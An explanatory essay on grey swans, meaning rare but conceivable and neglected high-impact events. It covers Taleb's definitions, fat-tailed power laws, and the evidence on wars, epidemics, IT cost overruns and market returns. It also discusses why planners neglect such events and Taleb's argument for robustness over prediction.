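# Grey swans: plausible but neglected events, and how scenario exercises can bring them into view

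## What white, grey and black swans are

A grey swan is a rare event with large consequences that people can conceive of and partly model beforehand, but that most plans leave out. The term comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, who contrasted it with the better-known black swan, a high-impact event that lies outside what a given observer expects or models. A white swan is an event that an informed observer should regard as nearly certain, even if nobody knows when it will happen. The colour depends on how much someone knew, or could have known, in advance, not on the size of the damage, which can be enormous in all three cases.

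The metaphor comes from an old European assumption that all swans were white. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (Santoli and Siebenbrunner, 2018) recounts that the Dutch skipper Antony Caen reported black swans in Australia in 1636, but people at home doubted the story until Willem de Vlamingh brought back specimens more than sixty years later. Philosophers use the episode to illustrate a limit of induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. Seeing white swans, however many, can't prove that all swans are white, because a single black one would disprove it. Taleb is interested in cases where a mistake of this kind is ruinous or very profitable.

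### Taleb's definitions

The best-known definition of a black swan comes from the prologue to Taleb's book *The Black Swan* (2007), the beginning of which is online as MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan*. In his definition, a black swan is an outlier, meaning that nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It also has an extreme impact, and after it happens, people invent explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb's examples include the war that began in 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the Internet and the stock market crash of 1987. He adds that surprise causes part of the harm. If people had expected the tsunami of December 2004, fewer of them would have lived on the coasts it struck, and a warning system would have been in place.

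Grey swans appear in the book's glossary as the "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan", named after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. Taleb describes them as black swans "that we can somewhat take into account", such as earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes, although nobody can work out their properties completely or calculate them precisely. In 2007, a grey swan was therefore still a kind of black swan, and the distinction was loose. Taleb includes the crash of 1987 among the black swans in the prologue but classes market crashes as grey in the glossary.

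Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, distinguished the two more sharply. Black swans fall outside what one can expect and model, while grey swans are large deviations that are very rare and matter a great deal but "remain consistent with statistical properties". One of his examples is the jump in the British pound after the Brexit referendum. The result was unexpected and the currency moved violently, but the size of the move was roughly what one would expect from the pound's statistics if one described them with the right kind of distribution.

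### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb sorts quantities into two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan no single observation can change the total much, but in Extremistan one can. Western Oregon University's *Taleb's Concepts of Mediocristan and Extremistan* quotes a thought experiment from his book that starts with a thousand randomly chosen people in a stadium. If the heaviest person on the planet joins them, that person makes up less than one percent of the crowd's weight. If Bill Gates joins them instead, he holds about 99.9 percent of the crowd's wealth. Height, weight and calorie consumption belong to Mediocristan. Taleb puts almost all social quantities, including book sales, in Extremistan.

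Mediocristan and Extremistan also differ in how extreme totals arise. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely combination is two people of 2.05 metres, rather than one of 4 metres and one of 10 centimetres. But if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Heights follow the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, in which a value more than three standard deviations above the average has a probability of 0.00135. Two such values in a row therefore have a probability of about 1.8 in a million. A single value more than six standard deviations above the average has a probability of about one in a billion, so it is about 1,800 times rarer than the pair. Disaster in Mediocristan therefore takes a series of bad events, while a single event is enough in Extremistan. This is why Taleb thinks that insurers should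 never write a policy without a cap where there is a risk of catastrophe.

The usual mathematical description of Extremistan is the power law. For large values, the chance that a quantity X exceeds x is then about

P(X > x) = C · x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α, the tail exponent, sets how fast larger events become rarer. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α, whatever the starting size. With α = 2, an event twice as large is four times as rare, and an event twice as large again is four times rarer still. Under a bell curve each further doubling cuts the chance far more steeply than the last. When very large values are common enough to dominate totals and averages, the distribution has a fat tail.

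Fat tails make rare upheavals much larger but not more frequent, though many readers of Taleb have taken him to say that they come more often. Under a bell curve, 68 percent of observations lie within one standard deviation of the average. With tails as fat as those in financial markets, the share rises to between 75 and 95 percent, so most days are quieter.

### Why the colour depends on the observer

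Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, illustrates the danger with a turkey that is fed every day for 1,000 days. Each day adds to its evidence that humans care about its welfare, so its confidence is highest on day 1,000, the day before it is killed. Its death is a black swan for the turkey and, as Taleb later put it, a white one for the butcher. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were likewise a black swan for the victims but not for the people who carried them out.

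Whether an event is grey also depends on the observer, and the difference may come only from the choice of formula. Under a standard bell curve, a deviation of ten units on the distribution's own scale has a chance of about 1 in 10²³, so anyone who relies on that curve will regard it as impossible, and it will be a black swan to them if it happens. Under a Student's t distribution with a tail exponent of 3, a convenient stand-in for a power law, the chance is 1 in 940, so the same event is grey to someone who uses that distribution. Both people may have studied the same data, since many distributions can fit one set of past events and differ only for more extreme ones.

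Taleb concludes that an objective model of black swans is impossible and would defeat the purpose of the idea. Others have tried to build one. De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Unexpected*, put a data set in the observer's place. They rank past events by size and use the shape of the ranking to estimate a ceiling, the largest size that the process can currently produce. If the biggest events bunch together at similar sizes, the record has probably come close to the ceiling. If sizes go on climbing in a straight line on logarithmic axes, the data give no hint of where the ceiling is. They then compute the "blackness" of a new event:

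β = (S_new − S_max) / (s_M − S_max)

S_new is the size of the new event, S_max is the previous record and s_M is the estimated ceiling. An event below the previous record has a negative score and is a white swan. An event that breaks the record but stays below the ceiling scores between 0 and 1 and is a grey swan. An event that scores above 1 is a black swan.

Their clearest black swan is the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 in March 1974, which killed 346 people, about twice as many as any earlier air accident in their data. Airlines had begun to fly wide-body jets a few years before, so the highest possible death toll had risen, but no accident in the data yet reflected this. An engineer who knew how many seats the new jets had could have raised the estimate before the crash. De Marzo and colleagues recommend looking at a system's surroundings for such jumps, which makes the judgement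 depend once more on what the observer chooses to look at.

Barth and Schreft (2025), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, want definitions that don't depend on the observer. They argue that policymakers who think of black swans as rare will try to get better at prediction, whereas those who accept that such events are unknowable will concentrate on a financial system that can withstand shocks from any source. Barth and Schreft therefore sort events by what was common knowledge at the time. White swans are well understood, and their probabilities can be estimated. Grey swans are known to be possible, but their probabilities are unknown. Black swans lie outside human experience and show that the accepted models were wrong. Events with smaller effects are called ducks. This makes their grey swan nearly the reverse of Taleb's, which is grey because a probability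 distribution covers it.

Santoli and Siebenbrunner also define black swans relative to an observer, but more strictly, as events that the observer cannot imagine at all. They prove from two axioms that such events must occur. The first is that some event occurs that is so bad that the observer can imagine nothing worse. The second is that for every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs. Together, these imply that something worse than the observer can imagine will occur. The proof relies mainly on the second axiom, which is hard to accept because it requires an endless series of ever worse events. The definition is useful even without the proof. Read strictly, it means that an event is no longer black once the observer has described it, so any event that people can write into a scenario is at most grey.

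### Three meanings of "grey swan"

The term "grey swan" is used today in three senses. Taleb uses it for an event that lies far out on a statistical distribution that fits the past. Physical scientists use it for events that are absent from the record but foreseeable from physics, such as a tropical cyclone stronger than any that has struck a particular coast. In everyday use, a grey swan is an event that people know is possible but think unlikely and ignore.

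An event often fits one of these senses but not another. A market crash that every trader is talking about can be a grey swan in the statistical sense, but it isn't neglected, as the everyday sense requires. A record-breaking cyclone may not fit the statistical sense, because there may be no past cases from which to fit a distribution. From here on, "grey swan" on its own has the meaning given at the outset, which takes neglect from everyday use and adds that people must be able to model the event at least in part. The statistical sense applies where the argument depends on distributions and tail exponents, and the physical sense where scientists simulate storms or floods that nobody has yet recorded. The foresight profession's term "wild card", which the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies and two partner organisations defined in 1992, is broader than any of these because it covers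 every low-probability, high-impact development, regardless of what anyone knew about it.

### The colour of Covid-19

In early 2020, the press widely called the coronavirus pandemic a black swan. The Week's *Is coronavirus really a black swan event?* quoted headlines from Politico and the New Yorker, and objected that the metaphor lets governments escape their responsibility to keep people safe. The label doesn't fit Taleb's own three attributes, because a pandemic is not an outlier in his sense. The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event* pointed out that infectious disease has killed more people than wars or natural disasters, and that hundreds of health experts had warned of the next outbreak. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King had also warned, in a book due out on 5 March 2020, that people must expect an epidemic from "a virus which does not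 yet exist", and they too rejected the label in Prospect.

Taleb, who coined the term "black swan", told Bloomberg Television on 31 March 2020 that its use for the pandemic irritated him. *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, a New Yorker article from that April, reports his view that the pandemic was wholly predictable and therefore a white swan. He had warned about the virus early. According to *Errors 101*, a collection of links on his website, he and two colleagues published a note urging caution on 25 January, when the virus had reportedly infected fewer than 2,000 people. Yet the prologue to his 2007 book, *The Black Swan*, lists epidemics among the things that follow "Black Swan dynamics". The two statements are compatible only if the prologue refers to the public, which does not expect an epidemic, and the later statement refers to informed people, who should.

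Covid-19 can also be called a grey swan, though more easily in some senses than in others. It fits the statistical sense well. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths from major pandemics over about 2,500 years and found their distribution extremely fat-tailed, so a very deadly outbreak is not an anomaly. The economic shock looks similar. Claims for unemployment benefit jumped by many standard deviations in March 2020, but the tail exponent hardly changed when Taleb added the new figure to the series. Covid-19 fits the physical sense only partly. The virus was new, but earlier pandemics were on record, and people could conceive of another without a model. It fits the everyday sense to the extent that governments had heard the warnings and prepared little.

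Whether an event is a white or grey swan depends mostly on which question one asks. A pandemic was almost certain to come eventually, but a pandemic in 2020 that shut down much of the world economy was improbable.

The rival schemes give different answers. Under De Marzo and colleagues' rule, Covid-19 is white when measured by deaths, because the Black Death killed far more people, while the 75 percent swing in the oil price between March and April 2020 is grey. A pandemic would have to kill more than 5.81 billion people to be black. That threshold reveals little about disease, because the catalogue behind it holds only 35 pandemics, too few to show a ceiling much below the whole human population.

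Barth and Schreft classify Covid-19 as a black swan, the 2003 SARS outbreak as grey and the 2009 H1N1 influenza as white. Calling Covid-19 black is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which the first pandemic in history was black and made later ones conceivable. They support the label with a checklist for use after the event, which covers official intervention, news coverage, coordination between jurisdictions, changes in private business and legislators' interest. These items all measure how strongly people reacted, which is weak evidence that nobody saw the event coming.

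The meaning of "white swan" has loosened in the same way. In February 2020 the economist Nouriel Roubini used the term for any foreseeable crisis that could disturb the world that year, as he recalled in Project Syndicate's *Revisiting the White Swans of 2020*. His usage is closer to a "grey rhino", the writer Michele Wucker's name for an obvious danger that people ignore, than to an event that is bound to happen.

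### Scenario exercises, reference classes and calibration

A scenario exercise can draw attention to a neglected event. It is a structured session in which people work out how one or more described futures could come about and what they would do in them. The participants need not agree on how likely those futures are. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, recommended a related method, scenario analysis, in a March 2026 speech. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Touts Benefits of Scenario Analysis to Strengthen Financial Stability*, Cook contrasted it with the stress tests that supervisors already run. Stress tests measure the first round of losses at individual banks, while scenario analysis explores hypothetical shocks across the whole system, such as the economic fallout if artificial intelligence falls short of expectations.

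To also assign a probability, one needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often an event happens. The result can depend heavily on which class one chooses. For Covid-19, one might count every major pandemic since antiquity, only those of the past century, or only coronavirus outbreaks, and each count gives a different frequency. Rare events also provide few past cases. In Taleb's rough illustration, it takes about 3,000 days of data to establish the frequency of something that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more if it happens once in 5,000.

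Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10 percent will happen. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so someone who put the chance of a pandemic in 2020 at 2 percent may have been perfectly calibrated.

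## Whether neglected events carry much of the risk

Grey swans matter for planning only if they cause a large part of the damage. Taleb thinks they do, but the idea combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a few events account for much of the total harm, that people left those events out of their plans, and that the events were plausible, meaning someone could have described a causal path to them beforehand that broke no known constraint. A danger can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a few earthquakes cause most earthquake deaths, but Japan does not neglect earthquakes.

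### How a power law concentrates harm

Suppose that every event is larger than some minimum size x_min and that the power law given earlier holds exactly, which makes its constant C equal to x_min^α. The smallest event in the top fraction p then has size x_min · p^(−1/α). If one adds up everything above that size and divides by the total, the top fraction turns out to hold

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

When α is 1.5, the exponent in this formula is 1/3, and the top 1 percent of events account for 0.01^(1/3), or about 22 percent, of the total. When α is 3, the exponent is 2/3 and the share is about 5 percent.

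| Tail exponent α | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |

The formula works only when α is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, so a share of the expected total is undefined. Any actual sample still has a finite total, but its average keeps jumping as larger events arrive. When α is below 1, the total of a large sample is on average 1/(1 − α) times its largest event, however many events the sample contains. With an α of 0.67, the total averages about three times the largest event.

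### Wars and epidemics

Deaths in war have one of the lowest tail exponents researchers have found. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) compiled data on 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They estimated a tail exponent, α, of about 0.67 from the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of these conflicts, α stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of 100,000 samples. It rose higher only when most of the removed conflicts were among the largest, such as the world wars.

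However, the historical records are poor. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is listed with 13 million casualties, which may be ten times too many. Historians also group many separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions, which creates very large single events in the distant past. When Cirillo and Taleb tested how much such errors matter by drawing each toll at random from between its lowest and highest estimates, the exponent hardly changed.

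An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average, which can't be right, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If y is the toll of a conflict, L the smallest toll they count and H the world's population, they replace y with

φ(y) = L − H · log((H − y) / (H − L))

This stretching hardly changes tolls far below H but makes tolls close to H enormous. The stretched numbers have no upper limit, so a power law can fit them. Cirillo and Taleb then convert the fitted curve back into real tolls and obtain a finite average, which they call the shadow mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties, after scaling to the population of 2015, the shadow mean is about 37 million. The recorded average is only 18 million, because history contains too few of the very largest wars. However, the size of this correction depends on the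 curve's shape where there are no data, since no conflict on the list killed more than 19 percent of the world's population.

The best-known dispute over such figures is about trends. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined, and some scholars describe the decades since 1945 as a "long peace". Cirillo and Taleb reply that conflicts with more than 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, and that the gaps varied by more than a century. Sixty years without such a war is therefore weak evidence that the danger has fallen, though they concede that it is equally weak evidence that nothing has changed. The dispute is relevant to neglect, because people easily forget a danger that strikes about once a century, but it doesn't affect the claim about concentration.

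Epidemics look even more lopsided. For their pandemic study, Cirillo and Taleb used a list of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Their central estimates add up to about 351 million deaths. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the influenza of 1918 and HIV/AIDS account for 82 percent of these deaths, and the 36 smallest epidemics together account for less than 0.2 percent. The total is 2.6 times the toll of the Black Death, almost exactly what 1/(1 − α) gives for their estimate of α, about 0.62.

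That estimate is uncertain because only 25 epidemics killed more than 200,000 people, the threshold where the fitted tail begins. Given its standard error, α could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. When Cirillo and Taleb changed every toll by up to 20 percent and dropped up to seven epidemics at random, the best estimate of α stayed below 1. Covid-19 appears on their list with only 133,500 deaths because they stopped counting in April 2020, but its later toll would put it among the ten deadliest.

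The shape of the tail is also in dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that they fit a log-normal distribution well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, and the average is finite. The power law fitted about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Corral also found that the estimate of α rises with the threshold, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

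The choice of curve matters for anyone who wants to calculate the chance of an epidemic worse than the Black Death. It matters much less for how concentrated the harm is, because both curves put most of it in a handful of epidemics. Under Corral's fitted log-normal, excluding tolls above today's world population, the deadliest 1 percent of epidemics account for about three quarters of all deaths.

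Even so, the worst epidemics may account for only a small share of all deaths. Scaled to today's population, the epidemics on the list killed about 6.1 billion people over some 2,450 years, or 2.5 million a year. That is about 4 percent of the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. Cirillo and Taleb argue against comparing contagious diseases with car accidents or falls from ladders, because epidemics, unlike falls, can multiply. The past average is also unreliable when a single future event could exceed the whole record. Their objection is a good one about future risk, but it doesn't show that epidemics were the main cause of past deaths.

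### IT projects and market returns

Cost overruns in information technology are a milder case with better data. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) compared actual and estimated costs for 4,677 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024), citing a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that almost one in five digital projects runs over budget by 50 percent or more, and that the average overrun among these is 447 percent. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than a fifth of projects account for roughly all of the average overrun.

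Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate. They report an exponent of 2.3 for the density, which is the relative frequency of each size. The density exponent is always one higher than the tail exponent used here, α, so α is 1.3. If the fit is right, the worst 1 percent of these projects account for about 35 percent of the sum of all their cost ratios.

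The ratio of final cost to budget is an imperfect measure of harm, because a small job can have a very large ratio. The largest, about 280, came from a job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. But spending was also concentrated, with one project costing $8.7 billion, about 15 percent of the $56.5 billion spent on the whole sample.

The exponent also depends on where the tail is taken to begin. If the tail includes every project that went over budget, α rises to 2.2 and the share of the top 1 percent falls to about 8 percent. If it starts at seven times the estimate, α falls below 1. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the power law with a log-normal distribution, which Corral found for epidemics, and the tests favoured the power law. To check whether mixing groups of projects with similar averages but different spreads had produced a false fat tail, they split the sample by size,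 type, duration and source, and found similar tails each time.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the tail is fat because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can spread to many. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each and started an overrun in one component at random. Most components had few or no connections, but one directly affected 75 others. The total costs roughly followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. The simulation shows that such chains of failure could produce the observed pattern, but it is weak evidence that they did, because the researchers built a few highly connected components into the model.

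Stock price changes have thinner tails. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues studied about 40 million five-minute price changes in the 1,000 largest American companies in 1994 and 1995, and found a tail exponent of about 3 for both gains and losses. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) reports a similar exponent, between 3.1 and 3.3, for daily changes in the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025. The widest of its main confidence intervals runs from 2.4 to 4.3. With exponents in that range, the top 1 percent of changes would account for between 3 and 7 percent of the total.

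Researchers disagree about whether a tail exponent of 3 is a law of markets or just a common value. Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż (2021), in *Financial Return Distributions*, reviewed decades of conflicting results and concluded that it isn't universal. Some assets have other exponents, some fit a different curve better, and price changes over longer periods look more like a bell curve. All the studies find heavy tails over short periods. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) adds that the estimates depend on the data and the chosen cutoff, a difficulty central to Taleb's case against prediction.

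A tail exponent of 3 may seem to settle the matter against grey swans in finance, since 95 percent of the movement then lies outside the top 1 percent of price changes. But a price change is not the same thing as a loss. Suppose that an investor's loss grows with the square of the price change, as it can for some holdings of derivatives. Then

P(X² > y) = P(X > √y)

and the tail exponent of the loss is half that of the price. An exponent of 3 becomes 1.5, and the share of the top 1 percent rises from 5 to 22 percent. Borrowing can have a similar effect, because a large enough fall in prices wipes out the borrower and spreads the loss to lenders.

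Taleb gives the extreme example of a portfolio of derivatives linked to British interest rates. Close to 99 percent of its variation between 1988 and 2008 came on the day the European Monetary System collapsed. Taleb calls this typical of social and economic data, but the evidence on ordinary share prices doesn't support this claim. The example better supports another of his points, that people's exposure to events matters more than the distribution of the events themselves.

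### Why people leave events out

Whether people neglect such events is partly a question for psychology. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the classic experiment, *Fault Trees*, in 1978. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show the ways a system can fail. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. They asked people to estimate how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

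People who saw the complete tree put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems" and 39 percent under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group saw the tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47 percent under "all other problems", but they put only 14 percent there. With a different set of branches missing, the figure should have been 61 percent but was 23 percent. Experienced mechanics also failed to make up for the missing branches.

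The labels may explain some of this, since a person who sees no branch for the starting system may reasonably put a faulty connection under the battery. But they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because vandalism and ignition faults have no obvious place among the remaining branches. People seem to have judged the tree as if it were nearly complete. A company's list of risks has the same weakness, because it usually ends with a line for "other" and readers have little sense of how much that line should contain. Listing the missing items separately also changes the probabilities people give, which matters for the use of scenarios.

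The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar mistake in 1962, in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". An event that nobody has thought seriously about looks strange, so people assume it is unlikely and see no reason to think about it, without ever estimating its probability. This circular reasoning explains why neglect can persist among capable, well-informed people.

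Some direct evidence of neglect comes from outside the laboratory. IT projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample typically reserved no more than 15 percent for unexpected costs, although more than a tenth of those with usable data cost over twice their estimate. In August 2007, during the financial crisis, the Wall Street Journal quoted a financial economist who, as Taleb recounts, was surprised by a series of market events that should have happened once in 10,000 years. That figure must have come from a model, because nobody has 10,000 years of market data. Anyone who relied on such a model would have had no reason to plan for those events.

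These examples show that neglect happens and suggest why, but they don't show how much of the world's harm comes from neglected events. To measure that, a researcher would have to take a full list of the worst disasters in some field and check what governments, companies or insurers had planned and spent beforehand. None of the studies of wars, epidemics or projects does this. The answer would probably be mixed. Governments planned at great length for nuclear war during the Cold War, for instance.

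### Why small chances add up

Neglect can also result from decisions that look sensible one at a time. Suppose that a planner has a list of twenty possible disasters, each with a 2 percent chance of happening in the next decade. It is reasonable to say of any one of them that it probably won't happen. If the twenty are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 67 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore

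1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

A planner who dismisses every event on the list has about a one in three chance of facing at least one of them within ten years, and a 55 percent chance within twenty. The planner may have been right to dismiss each event on its own, and erred only in dismissing the whole list.

This result assumes that the disasters are independent, which is rarely exactly true. If all twenty had one cause and always happened together, the chance of at least one in a decade would be only 2 percent, although the harm in that decade would be far greater. If no two could happen in the same decade, the chance would be 40 percent. Real lists often count one cause several times. The pandemic of 2020 also caused the collapse and rebound in the oil price, so a list with an entry for each would overstate the number of separate dangers.

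The result depends even more on the 2 percent figure. If the true chance of each event is 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one of the twenty is only about 4 percent. A long list of very unlikely events proves little, because anyone can lengthen it by inventing disasters. The calculation is therefore a reason to plan for unlikely events together, for example by keeping money or equipment that would help in many of them, but planners can't use it to decide which events belong on the list.

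### Hindsight and the disasters that never happened

The claim that the worst events were plausible beforehand is the hardest to test, because most of the evidence comes from looking back. After a disaster, journalists and officials search for warnings and usually find some. These searches show that a large share of past disasters were foreseeable, but planners need to know how often foreseeable disasters actually happen.

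The share of disasters that experts foresaw can differ greatly from the share of their warnings that came true. If experts described 1,000 plausible disasters at the start of a decade, and eight of the ten disasters that then occurred were on their list, they foresaw 80 percent of the disasters, but only 0.8 percent of their warnings came true. A historian who studies the ten disasters will conclude that people ignored clear warnings, even though an official who received all 1,000 at the time would have had good reason to doubt any one of them. Few people keep a record of the other 992 warnings, so most collections of ignored warnings make experts' foresight look better than it was.

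De Marzo and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. They applied their blackness score to ten record-breaking events, using only data from before each one. Six fell below the ceiling that earlier data implied and were therefore grey. These included the Second World War, the 1987 stock market crash and China's economic growth. The other four were black, including the First World War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

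Six of the ten records were within the expected range, which is mildly encouraging but weak support for the claim. De Marzo and colleagues chose the ten events themselves, and the set includes a skyscraper and the goal totals of two footballers. Their score is based only on an event's size, so it can't show whether anyone could have described how the event would come about. Sparse data also make a grey score easy to get. Their records of wars and stock market returns now imply no upper limit, so no future war or crash, however large, could count as black.

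Selection can also have the opposite effect and make rare disasters look less important than they are. Taleb points out that investors mostly see the records of firms that survived. A friend of his bought a package of risky mortgage loans because the trade had looked safe for thirty years, but one would expect the same quiet record before a rare collapse. The IT data have a similar gap. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data, but only 29 agreed, and the sample leaves out abandoned projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), which also uses data on project overruns, warns that projects outside its sample may have done worse than those in it.

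The choice of fields also introduces bias. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists many quantities with tail exponents near or below 1, including the sizes of corporate frauds, casualties in major earthquakes and the strength of solar flares. Such extremes occur in many unrelated fields, but the list was compiled to collect extreme cases, so it can't show how common they are among all harms. Many everyday harms, such as falls and road accidents, consist of large numbers of small events.

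Of the three claims, only concentration has strong support, and only in certain fields. It holds for wars and epidemics despite bad records, and for epidemics despite a dispute over which curve fits the data. For IT projects the evidence is good but the degree of concentration is uncertain, and for share prices it depends on what investors hold and how much they have borrowed. Experiments provide good evidence that people overlook what is missing from a list, but there is no measure of how much harm the missing items cause. Plausibility has the weakest support, because hardly anyone has counted the plausible disasters that didn't happen. None of these studies measures the share of harm from events that were both plausible and neglected, which the case for grey swans depends on. Estimating that share without hindsight would require lists of possible disasters that people wrote down in advance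 and kept, including the disasters that never happened.

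## Taleb's view: protect against such events and do not try to predict them

Taleb thinks planners do not need a list of possible disasters, because they can limit the damage without knowing which disaster is coming. People often ask him what the next big black swan will be, and in Euromoney's *Nassim Taleb's five ways to beat black swans* he replies that the question misses his point. He thinks nobody can predict it and that the sensible response is robustness, the ability to absorb a large shock from any source. His argument also applies to grey swans, because he doubts that anyone can estimate the probability or size of an extreme event, even one people can already imagine.

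Taleb made this case in *The Fourth Quadrant*, the 2008 essay that contains the story of the turkey. He starts by observing that some decisions are much more sensitive to a wrong forecast than others.

### Two kinds of decision and two kinds of randomness

A simple decision depends only on whether something happens. Someone who bets $10 on a football team loses $10 whether the team loses by one goal or by six. A complex decision also depends on the size of the event. An investor who is right 99 percent of the time can still be ruined by a large loss in the other 1 percent.

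Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, a more technical version of the essay, writes the payoff from an event of size x as a function f(x). If p(x) is the probability density of x, the average payoff is

∫ f(x) p(x) dx

For a bet on whether x will pass some threshold, the payoff f(x) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the average payoff is the probability of passing it. For a loss that grows in proportion to the size of the event, f(x) = x, and one enormous event can outweigh thousands of small ones. Taleb counts insurance, epidemics, terrorism and natural catastrophes among the complex cases.

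He then divides randomness into the thin-tailed kind found in Mediocristan and the fat-tailed kind found in Extremistan. Together the two distinctions give four quadrants.

| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple payoff** | Forecasts are safe (a casino bet) | Forecast errors do limited harm (a fixed bet on whether a war will start) |
| **Complex payoff** | Statistical methods mostly work (the total weight of an aircraft's passengers) | The fourth quadrant: errors are large and costly (a bank's losses in a crash) |

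Taleb accepts using the best available model everywhere except in the fourth quadrant, where he thinks having no model is better than having just any model. A bad model can do harm because people take more risk when they trust it. Taleb, Goldstein and Spitznagel argue in *The Six Mistakes Executives Make in Risk Management* that this happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' risk models increased their exposure instead of limiting it. The fourth quadrant also includes cases where nobody knows a quantity's distribution, because Taleb treats such quantities as fat-tailed.

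Simple events can follow very stable patterns. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, looked at whether it rained in Amsterdam each day from 1971 to 2008, and found that it did on about half of the days. A forecaster who always predicted the previous day's weather would have been right 69 percent of the time, and could have worked out in advance how often the method would fail.

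### Why rarer events need more data and more theory

People can only infer probabilities from the events they observe, and the inference becomes less reliable as the events get rarer. If something happens on average once in 1,000 days, there is a 37 percent chance that it will not happen in a given stretch of 1,000 days. Even the 3,000 days that Taleb suggests would contain only about three cases, and the standard error of the estimated frequency would be about 58 percent of the frequency. Reducing it to 10 percent would take about 100 cases, or more than 270 years of daily data.

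Planners who lack data on rare events have to rely on theory. They choose a distribution that fits the ordinary events and extend it to sizes nobody has observed. The rarer the event, the more their estimate depends on that choice. Their estimates are therefore least reliable for the rarest events, which in some fields also do the most damage.

Taleb illustrated the problem with 43 series of daily prices, covering currencies, share indices, commodities and interest rates over 16 to 56 years. For each series, he calculated the kurtosis, a common measure of how fat the tails are, and how much of it came from the single largest day. For 10,000 observations from a bell curve, that share would be about 0.6 percent. It was 79 percent for the S&P 500 share index and 94 percent for silver, so an analyst who left out the largest day would have found a much lower kurtosis in either series. But one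 day accounted for more than half of the kurtosis in only seven of the 43 series, and for wheat the share was 2 percent. Kurtosis is also especially unstable because it raises every deviation to the fourth power.

A longer record helps only if the process stays the same. Makridakis and Taleb compared daily changes in the Dow Jones index and in the temperature in Paris from 1900 onwards. The typical size of the temperature changes hardly varied from decade to decade, but the standard deviation of the Dow's changes was 1.85 percent in the 1930s and 0.65 percent in the 1960s. From 1900 to 2007, the Dow moved by more than four standard deviations on 184 days, whereas a bell curve would produce about two such days. In the 1970s its changes were close to a bell curve, so an analyst who relied on data from that decade would have been badly unprepared for the crash of 1987.

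Makridakis and Taleb conclude that most real-life series behave like the Dow. But they give only a few examples, and the rain, temperature and human height data in the same paper are all much less erratic. Their evidence is convincing for financial markets but doesn't show how common such series are elsewhere.

### How a small error in the tail exponent grows

A power law might seem to solve the problem, since it has a single number, α, to estimate. But Taleb calculated α more than 40,000 times from different samples of economic data and found an average error of more than one unit. An error of that size has a very large effect on the chance of an extreme event. For an event 100 times the minimum size, the chance is

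100^(−2) = 1 in 10,000 if α is 2

100^(−3) = 1 in 1,000,000 if α is 3

The two answers differ by a factor of 100. They differ by a factor of 10 for an event ten times the minimum size, and by a factor of 1,000 for one 1,000 times the minimum size. The error in the estimate therefore grows in direct proportion to the size of the event.

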